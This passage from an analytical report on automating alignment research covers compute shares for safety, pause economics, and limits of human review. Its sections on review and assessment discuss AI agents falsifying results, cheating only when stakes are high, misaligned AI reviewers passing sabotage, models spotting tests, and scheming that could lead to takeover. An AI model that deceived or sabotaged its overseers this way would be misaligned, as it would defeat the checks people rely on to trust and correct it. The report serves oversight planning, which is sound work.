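The 6% is safety's share of research compute, which leaves out the chips that serve customers. If research takes between half and three quarters of a developer's compute, safety gets about 3% to 4.5% of the total. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so safety work might have had at least 30,000 to 45,000. That would be enough for 30 to 45 pairs of large two-week training runs every four weeks, if the safety teams did nothing else with their chips.

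Anthropic measured its own figure over a single week, and no outside auditor appears to have checked it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published comparable figures. Outsiders therefore use substitutes, such as staff counts and publications. Glass.ai's disputed count of safety staff comes to about 3% of employees. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* had a language model sort the titles of companies' publications into safety, capabilities and other topics. However, companies choose what to publish, and a title doesn't show how much compute the work used.

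Even an honest auditor would have to decide what counts as safety. Suppose that, out of every 100 chips, a company uses three for alignment experiments, four for testing models before release and eight for monitoring its own AI agents. It could truthfully report that 3%, 7% or 15% of its chips go to safety, but only the alignment experiments are the kind of research the copies would do.

Some work also serves two purposes. OpenAI argues that responsible development requires alignment and safety work to be tightly integrated with other work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes models better at following instructions, which helps with alignment and makes them easier to sell. A company that counted all such training as safety would appear to devote a large share of its compute to safety, even if it ran no additional experiments on deception.

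Monitoring can use a lot of chips by itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute needed for whatever it covers. If a company used half its chips for research and monitored all of it this way, the monitoring would take about 8% of all its chips, which is more than Anthropic's figure for safety as a whole. Such monitoring could make automated researchers safer to use, but it would not produce any alignment research.

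### Moving from 5% to 25%

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If it raises the safety share to 25%, safety research gets five times as much compute. The share left for everything else falls from 95% to 75%, a cut of about a fifth.

The effect on the window depends on who gives up the 20 points. Gan assumes the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving the compute slows the pace to 71% of what it was. He also assumes the developer's chips double every six months. Under those assumptions, a window that would otherwise last six months changes as follows.

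| Who gives up 20 points | Capability research | Customers | Pace of capability research | Length of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (safety stays at 5%) | 50% | 45% | 100% | 6 months |
| Customers | 50% | 25% | 100% | 6 months |
| Both, in proportion | 39.5% | 35.5% | 89% | 6.6 months |
| Capability research | 30% | 45% | 77% | 7.4 months |

If the extra chips come from customers, safety researchers still have only six months to use them, so they can run more experiments in parallel but not more in sequence. If the chips come from capability research, dangerous models also arrive about six weeks later, which leaves time for three more two-week training runs, each building on the last. For questions that need long chains of experiments, the extra six weeks could help more than the extra chips.

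If a developer already has a thousand times today's research labour, with ρ at −0.2 and λ at 0.5, giving alignment five times the chips for both copies and experiments would make research nearly four times as fast. Running five times as many copies with no more chips for experiments would make it only 1.3 times as fast.

Slowing capability research also has a safety drawback. Gan separates the danger that builds up each month a capable model is in use from the danger of each new step in capability. Slower progress increases the first, because the developer spends longer at every level, and leaves the second unchanged. Safety knowledge reduces both.

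He then asks whether taking chips from customers or from capability research reduces the danger with less loss of service to customers. His answer depends on who could use the chips that capability research frees when it finishes. If customers would get them, each month of delay to that research deprives customers of a lot of service, so it is better to take chips from customers now. If customers couldn't use them, delay matters little to customers, and the chips should come from capability research. In his main case, the answer changes at a customer share of 63.5% after completion. The result differs for a developer that already spends very heavily on research. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one leading developer, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. He finds that taking chips from capability research would then mean less loss of service,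 even if customers could use every chip it released.

In Gan's main example, customers give up services worth about two months of their normal use, and the developer uses much of the extra safety compute early. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures come from assumptions about risk, and Gan presents them as a conditional scenario. He also assumes the developer can reach each level of capability up to 12 months late without losing to a rival, a much longer delay than a close race would allow.

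### A coalition that spends its lead

Finnveden bases his labour estimate on a cautious coalition that stops improving its models and then gives all its compute to alignment until its rivals catch up.

If the number of chips is fixed, a one-month lead lets the coalition put one month of its whole compute into safety. A developer that gave safety 25% of its compute for six months would use one and a half months' worth, and one that gave 5% would use about nine days' worth. The coalition therefore needs a lead of more than six weeks to beat a steady 25%. Its advantage is that it uses the compute at the end, when the copies are most capable. In Gan's model, it is better to use compute early, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer, unless safety research quickly becomes more productive. Automated researchers are a good reason to think it might. But however good the copies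 are, they can fit only two rounds of two-week experiments into a final month.

Finnveden raised most of the objections himself. If a competitor stole the coalition's models, the lead would vanish at once, and the coalition would mainly have given careless developers dangerous AI sooner. Training is expensive, so the coalition might have to sell access to its models, which could reveal how it made them. To keep its lead, it also has to advance as fast as its rivals will when they reach the same level. If they will use AI to speed up their research, the coalition has to do so first, and doing so will probably become dangerous at some point.

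The coalition would then have to stop at the right moment. It would need to be confident that its models were safe to use, which is a harder condition to meet than the models being safe, and its leaders would have to give up the race while they were winning it. Finnveden found it very easy to imagine well-meaning people getting this catastrophically wrong. He thought preparation would help, since how much work people could safely hand to AI systems would depend on earlier alignment research. He still found a plan with such a short deadline frightening, and thought a collective slowdown would be much safer.

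### Cotra's proposals

Cotra's main worry is that developers will move little AI labour to safety. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she called this the most likely way for the plan to fail, ahead of alignment being too hard. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might put only 100 of them on safety. That could be more than the number of people it had working on safety before, but it is 0.1% of the labour.

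Large companies are bad at sudden changes, so Cotra wants the safety share to rise steadily as the systems improve. She would also like companies to report how they divide human labour, the running of AI models and fine-tuning between safety and capabilities. A law could require half of all compute to go to safety, but somebody would have to define safety research and send auditors to ask every team leader what the team was doing. She doubts that governments have regulators with enough technical expertise for that. If companies agreed on a share among themselves, they would probably violate antitrust law.

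She treats a pause as a matter of degree. Developers could put any share of AI labour into building better AI, from nearly all of it to none, and could redirect part of it at several points. If the change from automated AI research to vastly superhuman systems looked likely to take a year, she would want to stretch it to ten years or more, advancing slowly throughout.

Foundations could pay for some of the safety work directly. More than 80% of the grant money at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) pays people's salaries. Cotra thinks that within a few years most of it might be spent on access to AI models or on renting chips for them. She suggests tracking this spending separately, so that a foundation can see whether it is growing as fast as the models improve. The foundation would also have to make decisions faster, because a junior employee's proposal may now pass through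 two to four layers of approval, a process unsuitable for committing a billion dollars.

Anthropic's April experiment cost $22 per hour of a copy's work, including the experiments. At that rate, a billion dollars would buy about 45 million hours, or about 23,000 researcher-years, which is as much labour as the present field does in 23 years. A billion dollars is only about a week of OpenAI's planned spending on compute for 2026.

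The price would probably rise above $22. A developer that sold time on its models during the window would be giving up chips it could use to train its next model, and might charge more to make up for it. Cotra suggests that foundations protect themselves by holding shares in companies such as Nvidia, whose value should rise along with the price of chips. They could also own chips, rent them out in normal times and take them back when the window opens. They would then need a deal with a developer to run its newest models on those chips.

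A company far ahead of its rivals might refuse to sell its best models at any price. Cotra bets that this won't happen at the start, because she expects the leading companies to be within about a month of one another and to need the income. She is much less sure about later, because the gaps may widen once AI systems are improving themselves. So a foundation would do best to buy early in the window, when the models for sale are weaker than later ones but still close to the best in existence.

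Outside researchers have far less compute than this now. Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research in February, about 80 minutes of its planned compute spending for the year. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the pledge runs over five years, or about $50 million a year. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers researchers free use of 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. One pair of large training runs would occupy all 80 for nearly a year, even if the chips were as fast as H100s.

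### The commercial case for a small share

Customers' money pays for future chips, so a company that turns customers away now may have less compute later for everything, including safety. On this argument it should grow first, since 5% of a stock five times as large is as much as 25% of today's. That is reasonable if the window is several years away, but not once a six-month window has opened, because even a company whose chips double every six months needs 14 months to grow fivefold.

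Investors add to the pressure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Anthropic plans one of the largest share offerings in history. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its managers have to weigh wider interests as well as profit, but that status does not require a minimum amount of safety research.

Rivals are the harder problem. Rodriguez (2026) argues that every week a company holds back, its competitors can release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers. A company that pauses for a month today loses about a month, but if a competitor's copies were doing all of its research, they might make several months of progress during the pause, so the gap would keep growing. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI has said in its safety rules since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk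 system without similar protections.

The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports a similar argument from Anthropic, that a pause by one developer would mostly change who leads, and that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it. If a developer moves 20 percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety, it falls about six weeks behind in six months. If its closest rival starts one month behind, that rival reaches the dangerous models first, and the window is only about a month longer than it would have been.

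The concern about falling behind rivals is a much weaker argument against taking chips from customers, because doing so doesn't slow the developer's own capabilities progress. The company loses revenue, and perhaps users who don't come back, but it can keep up with rivals for as long as investors will pay for the chips. A developer that says it can't slow down alone could still increase safety research's share of its compute this way.

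### What the 2026 pauses moved

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and signs that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said these events had made the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. The Next Web reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened its research systems and searched them for weaknesses. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, and smaller runs tested the safeguards.

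Some compute therefore went to safety in the broad sense, but there seems to be no public figure for how much. Testing whether a model can escape its sandbox is also different from working out how to align it. The rest of the compute could have gone to customers or to other capability research. The same doubt applies to the delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced in November, because a company that postpones a training run can use the chips for work other than safety.

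Short pauses could not have changed the safety share of compute much anyway. If the training that OpenAI stopped had been using 10% of its chips, and all of them had gone to alignment for the two weeks, the safety share averaged over six months would have risen by less than one percentage point. A six-week delay to a run that needed 30% of a developer's chips would add about seven points to the six-month average if all those chips went to alignment.

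Public calls for restraint have mostly been about the speed of AI development. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that in July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their statement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September.

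Researchers outside the companies have proposed specific shares. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and others asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project wants minimum shares for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see, and its plans often keep research compute below 20%. No leading developer appears to have adopted any of these numbers.

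ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, suggests a smaller demand that companies might accept. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The figure of 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of the cost of building a plant. ptd concedes that this is not enough, and the timing is a problem as well. The AI Futures Project estimates that systems better than the top human experts will score about 210. By ptd's reckoning, five points on the index used to correspond to one doubling of the length of task a model can complete, so the higher share would begin only one doubling before such systems arrived.

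## How much human reviewers can check

A developer that gave safety research 25% of its compute would still need people to decide which of its AI agents' results to believe. Suppose 10,000 agents each produce one result a day, such as a new training method with its test scores, and each of 200 reviewers needs four hours to check one. In an eight-hour day, the team can check 400 results, or 4%, leaving 9,600 waiting for review.

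Agents work at weekends and reviewers mostly don't, so the share of results checked is nearer 3%. Over 26 weeks the agents would produce 1.82 million results and the reviewers would check 52,000. If the agents then stopped, the same team would need another 17 years to check the rest. To keep up from the start, the developer would need 7,000 reviewers, about seven times as many people as now do technical alignment research.

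If the developer relied only on results that a person had checked, reviewers would limit the pace of progress, because extra agents would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of checked results. If each result is worth a month of a human researcher's work, 52,000 checked results would equal a little over four years of work by today's field of about 1,000 people, which would produce 12,000 such results a year. If each is worth a week, they would equal one year of the field's work. Reviewers could do better by picking the most promising results, but they would need some way to spot them without reading the rest.

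Review also delays each chain of experiments. In 180 days, copies that never stop could run 8,640 half-hour experiments one after another. If a person had to spend four hours on each result before the next experiment, a chain with its own full-time reviewer would complete about 260. Under the same rule, a chain of two-week training runs would lose at most about one of its 12 rounds.

Results may also have to wait for a free reviewer. If they arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others, a standard formula gives the average wait for a single reviewer:

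average wait = review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of working time the reviewer is busy. If each review takes four hours, a result waits four working hours when the reviewer is busy half the time, 36 hours at 90% and 76 hours at 95%. Results wait much less when a team of reviewers shares one queue, but a developer that wants quick answers still has to leave some of its reviewers' time free.

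### The work left to people

In automated research, people now choose the questions, approve code and compute, check results, and decide which results to act on. Only some of this work grows with the amount of research.

Human review will back up at approving code and checking results, because that work grows almost in step with the number of agents. The other work grows more slowly. Choosing questions depends on the number of projects, and in Anthropic's April experiment, nine copies of a model spent a combined 800 hours on a single question. Approving compute depends on the number of large experiments, which the chips limit. If 10,000 chips can run only ten pairs of large training runs in four weeks, one person can read all ten plans. Deciding what to act on depends on how many models the developer trains, and it will train few in six months.

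Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and similarly found that, in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, judging which results to trust and recognising a dead end.

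That advantage may not last. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a session in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Claude Opus 4.5 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, five months later, did so 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice was poor, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions, so the test shows that models are improving but not that they have overtaken researchers.

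### A software company that doubled its output

Software companies already have this queue. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague is supposed to review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studies one company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

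The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after adopting the tools with how output changed for others at the company whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

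The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more active developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

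The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. So each reviewer gave about as much careful attention as before, and the additional code got a quick approval or no human review. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

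Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools.

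The low rate of reverted changes is less reassuring for alignment research than for software products. Customers complain when software breaks, but a probe that wrongly classifies a model as honest doesn't cause a crash that would reveal the mistake.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared their later output. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three generations of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone), as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

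| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that each step still needs, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and that work. This corresponds to a ρ of −3 in the CES formula that economists apply to thinking and compute. With equal weights and a fixed amount of human effort, even unlimited AI output would raise a step's output by only 26%. At a ρ of −0.4, the figure Erdil and Barnett use for compute, output could grow to about six times its starting level. The true weights may differ, but by this estimate human effort is a much tighter limit than compute.

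However, releases also depend on things other than review, such as whether a developer thinks a product is ready for the public. The limit has loosened as the tools have improved. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, compared with 30% for all three generations of tools together. The newer agents write code and also do some of the later steps.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. Use of alignment results could likewise fail to rise if agents write them faster than anyone can read them.

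Research papers take more expert time to review than pull requests. In the Princeton-led study of open-ended research, an agent had six days for each paper. A thousand such agents would write 30,000 papers in six months. If three experts each spent four hours on every paper, the reviews would take 360,000 hours. That is six months of full-time work for about 360 people, more than a third of the technical field. Both of the study's expert reviewers recommended rejection, mainly for faults in the basic approach, which a hurried reader might miss if the engineering looked competent.

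### Ways to check more

The simplest way to get more from 200 reviewers is to have them check results at random. If an agent falsifies one result, a 4% audit has a 4% chance of catching it. If it falsifies 25, the chance of catching at least one is 64%, and for 100 it is 98%. Since all the copies share the same weights, catching one agent is evidence about the others. If reviewers check 400 random results and find no serious fault, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.75% of results are seriously flawed, which still allows up to 75 flawed results a day.

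Audits therefore suit work where a few errors do little harm. They work poorly when a single result determines how the developer trains its next model, or when agents do routine work honestly and cheat only if the stakes are high. Reviewers can reduce both risks by checking every result the developer plans to act on and sampling the rest.

AI reviewers can read everything, but they miss a lot. Anthropic found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Those bugs had already got past its engineers, so the reviewer might catch a larger share of ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* advertises a more thorough system that runs several agents on each change. It reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, though some of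 those comments may be wrong or trivial.

An AI reviewer that catches only a third of faults can still help people choose what to read. Suppose 100 of a day's 10,000 results have a serious fault, and the reviewer flags 33 of them along with 5% of the sound ones. That makes 528 flagged results. If the 200 people check 400 of these, they find about 25 faults, compared with about four if they chose 400 results at random. About 75 faulty results would still get through. A reviewer with the same weights as the AI researchers will tend to miss the same mistakes they do, and a misaligned one might let sabotage through on purpose.

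A developer can also make each review shorter. At one hour per result instead of four, the 200 reviewers would cover 16% of a weekday's output, and at ten minutes 96%. Standard write-ups, fixed before the results arrive, help shorten reviews because the reader knows where to look and the agent can't change its account afterwards. Chen and colleagues required them in the August study because their agents produced more methods than a person could check by rerunning. In ten minutes, a reviewer can understand a clear claim but can rarely find out whether it is true. Many ten-minute reviews would probably resemble the silent approvals at the software company.

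Mathematical proofs can be checked by a program called a proof assistant, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A person then needs to read the theorem and its definitions but can skip the proof, however long it is. This nearly eliminates the wait for human review when the work ends in a theorem. The reviewer still has to judge whether the theorem describes real models. A proof that some training rule prevents deception would be of little use if its definition of deception left out half-truths.

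Agents can also repeat each other's experiments. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. Rerunning the same code catches invented numbers and missing steps, but it also reproduces any mistake in the design. To catch those mistakes, a second group of agents has to rebuild the experiment from the question alone. Replicating half-hour runs takes little compute, but a developer with enough compute for only ten pairs of large training runs would have to drop five of them to repeat the other five.

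People save the most time when they review a procedure once and then accept what it produces. In the August study, Chen and colleagues approved each test once, then let it score every attempt. Suppose the 10,000 daily results come from 100 such procedures, and a person needs a full week to examine one. The 200 reviewers could then examine each procedure twice a week. But a fault they miss affects every result accepted from that procedure, and the agents may look for one, as the copies did in the April study.

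### Cotra's dilemma

All these methods require people to trust something they haven't read. Cotra's dilemma is that checking everything slows the work, but not checking could give misaligned systems the power to take over. She told 80,000 Hours that very fast progress is possible only if AI systems do most of the management, approval and review as well as the research, because there is a limit to how fast people can work.

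One reason to check everything is that people will know little about the first automated researchers, which might sabotage the work. Developers can learn whether to trust these systems only by checking their work for some time. Giving up those checks may be hard to reverse. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. If that happened, assigning more reviewers later would not restore the old level of scrutiny. Organisations may also check less because they are short of reviewers, before the AI has earned their trust. The software company kept up with its growing output by letting work bypass human review.

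Cotra also explained that a quick look is a poor substitute, because rewarding an AI system for plans that seem good on reading trains it to write plans that seem good, and these may not work in practice.

However, checking everything would limit 10,000 agents to what 200 people can read. That might be one to four field-years in six months, while capability research, where a test score is often enough to judge a result, goes much faster. A developer that insisted on checking everything could lose its lead to a rival that didn't, and the rival's models would then be the main concern. Human review is also far from perfect, since very good engineers had missed the bugs in Anthropic's test. AI systems are in some ways easier to supervise than people. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave logs, chains of thought and records of internal activity, and that a company can monitor them continuously,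 which human staff would not accept.

A developer can let agents in a sandbox use unchecked results to guide further experiments, and require people to check anything that would change how it trains a model, monitors its agents or gives them access to its systems. A few dozen such decisions a day would fit easily within 400 reviews. But each decision would rest on hundreds of results that nobody had read, so this would only reduce the dilemma.

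Cotra wants companies to report what fraction of their code changes AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, to show how far they have already gone. At the software company, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by the end of the study and 32% had no human review. So between 22% and 32% were written by AI and had no human review.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies also look back at how well their past oversight worked. A cautious developer could start with about 280 agents, whose results 200 reviewers can check in full. It could then recheck a sample in much greater depth to see what the reviewers missed, and add agents as they missed less. Two months of this would take a third of a six-month window, so the developer would do better to begin earlier, with weaker models. However, a good record with weaker models is only partial evidence about stronger ones.

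## Which alignment problems can absorb this much labour

Reviewers can check some results much faster than others. If an agent claims that its training method cuts a model's compliance with harmful requests from 40% to 10%, a reviewer can run the test again. But a reviewer can only reason about whether the test measures the right thing. How much a thousand copies could achieve in six months depends on how much of alignment research produces claims that somebody can check by rerunning a test.

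### From crisp tasks to fuzzy ones

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) places research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy, an idea taken from Leike. A crisp task, such as checking whether a proof is correct, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a paper's results imply, has no clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree.

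Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Nobody can write an exact rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because an AI system that learns from people's verdicts will learn their mistakes too.

David Africa, who reviewed one of the agent-written papers in the Princeton-led study, lists five properties that decide how soon AI will take over a research task: how easily people can check the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields of knowledge the task combines. He puts tasks such as running a standard set of tests on a new model among the quickest to automate.

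Making a model more resistant to jailbreaks is among the crisper alignment problems. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into doing something it should refuse, and public benchmarks such as HarmBench measure how often this works. An agent can change the training, run the benchmark and soon learn whether the score improved. Anthropic's automated researchers did well on problems of this kind. But an agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses still has to use judgement in deciding which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the model's replies.

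Finding a circuit, a group of parts inside a model that together carry out one computation, is a little less well defined. Suppose an agent claims that a model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first activating a feature for Texas. Another agent can replace that feature with the one for California and see whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. It is harder to check that the circuit explains the whole behaviour. The model may compute the answer differently when asked in French, and experts may disagree about how much of a behaviour a circuit has to account for.

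Choosing a measure of deception is fuzzier still. For example, a measure that compares what a model says with and without pressure would miss a model that tells the same lie in both situations, or one that misleads people with true statements. Researchers can test the measure on models they have trained to lie, but those models lie in the ways the researchers thought of. Nobody has a benchmark for ranking measures of deception, so people have to argue about which is best.

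Judging whether a model is safe to deploy combines all these difficulties. Someone has to turn test scores, interpretability results and experiments on weaker models into one estimate of risk. The only direct test is to release the model and see whether it does serious harm.

### Empirical, conceptual and direct work

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) sorts the work by what it produces. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, taking as given what alignment means and how to measure it. Conceptual research means working out what developers should aim for, how to get there and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned. He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

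He expects AI systems to take over empirical research first, because it needs nearly the same skills as research that makes AI more capable. Companies are already building those skills, so he sees little reason for people who care about safety to speed this up. They can add more by preparing work for the AI systems to do, especially by specifying better metrics for them to improve.

Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, although the people who run alignment experiments usually design the benchmarks too, and often find that the hardest part. On this division, an agent that raises a model's score on a jailbreak benchmark is doing empirical research, and one that proposes a new definition of deception is doing conceptual research. Agents could automate everything in an empirical project except the choice of benchmark, which would be left to people.

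Direct work includes checking a model's training data and tasks for anything that might teach bad behaviour, supervising the model during training, and grading its answers in place of human raters. Cotton-Barratt imagines an extreme version in which an AI system that already cares somewhat about being aligned reflects on each proposed change to itself. He compares this to meditation rather than brain surgery on oneself. The system could apply its full intelligence to the problem, but its developers would struggle to be confident that it was aligned enough to begin.

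Cotton-Barratt thinks that good automated conceptual research would come close to solving the whole alignment problem, since it could work out how to automate the rest and how far to trust the results. He calls this "winning". Automated empirical and direct work could achieve "not losing", or keeping each generation of AI safe enough to avoid catastrophe while people work on automating conceptual research. A developer might align one model by direct work but be unable to tell whether the same techniques would work on the next.

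He also warns against relying too much on measurement. People may become better at designing sound training than at measuring its effects. If so, a developer that let thousands of agents optimise its best alignment metric might end up with a worse model than one that followed its best guess about how to train.

### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about how far empirical work can go. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), his intermediate goal is AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which is much the same as that of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

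Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they can check whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, such as physics and biology, they also have to ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can settle many disputes with further experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they have been much worse at reaching agreement.

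He argues that much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, so they can use agents to do a great deal of it. Those agents, he says, can run experiments on evaluation itself, for example by testing which ways of combining human and AI reviewers catch the most errors, or how behaviour learnt on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. People can then use the improved evaluation methods to automate conceptual research.

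One LessWrong reader objected that normal science depends on conceptual thinking more than Carlsmith allows. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found two figures from different experiments, about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating either experiment would give the same figure as before. The reader believes one experiment relied on an unstated assumption, apparently that the chemicals leave the gap between nerve cells only by being reabsorbed. More measurements would not reveal that mistake unless somebody questioned what the experiment was measuring.

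Carlsmith replied that he classes research by the tools available for checking it, not by the kind of thinking it needs. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but other people could test its predictions. Once somebody suggests that the two experiments measured different things, biologists can test that too. The reader answered that an AI system's criticisms are easier to check than its approval. A person can usually tell whether the system is right that a paper is missing an idea, but has no good way to check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith's first step therefore holds for errors that somebody suspects, and is much less secure for those that nobody has thought of.

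Normal science also took time to build its good record. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley published their evidence against it in 1887, and in 1905 Einstein published a theory that made the aether unnecessary. Those 18 years are 36 times as long as a six-month window. Agents could repeat short experiments much faster than physicists did, but they might share the assumption that needed questioning. Bowkis and colleagues use the case to show that science corrects its mistakes through repeated attempts, and add that psychology, where theories are harder to test, has corrected itself less well.

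The Princeton-led study gives some support to Carlsmith on this point. Its two questions were normal science by his definition, and the human reviewers could tell that the agents had answered them badly, so the difficulty there was in doing the research rather than evaluating it.

Carlsmith is reassured that companies also want AI systems to do biology and physics, and will have to learn to evaluate that work. But he worries that they may automate AI research long before the other sciences, so those lessons would come too late to help alignment. Another reader doubted that companies need to learn to evaluate the work at all. An investor could give an AI system $100,000, promise it a reward if it made $1 billion and then passed a year of checks for fraud, and profit without being able to judge any of its plans. Most business failures become visible eventually, but an alignment failure may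 do so only when it is too late to correct.

The step from experiments to conceptual research is the least secure. A reader asked why a better understanding of how models learn would help anyone judge an untestable idea. Carlsmith proposes studying how skill carries over from easier problems to harder ones. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems too hard for them to check. The reader replied that a model might learn to produce whatever looks good to people, in which case it would do well at every level of difficulty people can check and fail at the next.

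Carlsmith tentatively thinks that people can build AI researchers as good as the best humans without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He concedes that the case for trusting those researchers would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one accurate estimate of risk.

### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on that estimate, which they call an overall safety assessment. In their model of the plan, each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden aim. They assume that the current agents are not sabotaging the work. They also set aside the case in which the agents and people can't find a way to align the next model, because the developer would then know that it had failed. They are concerned about an assessment that is convincing but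 wrong.

Developers can't measure alignment directly. A company can measure how well a model programs, but to judge whether a model would betray it, the company has to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, probes and experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and then decide how much each one reveals about the real model. Engineers also rely on partial tests of bridges, but a model, unlike a bridge, can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", so that the model under test can see what it is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

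Bowkis and colleagues also argue that errors will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to find them. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors of a kind that reviewers notice and 10 of a kind they miss. The developer trains the agent to avoid every error that reviewers mark, and the noticeable ones fall from 100 to 1. Reviewers see a 99% improvement, but the total has fallen by only 90%, and ten of the eleven remaining errors are of the kind they miss. Human researchers also learn to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI training optimises for approval more strongly.

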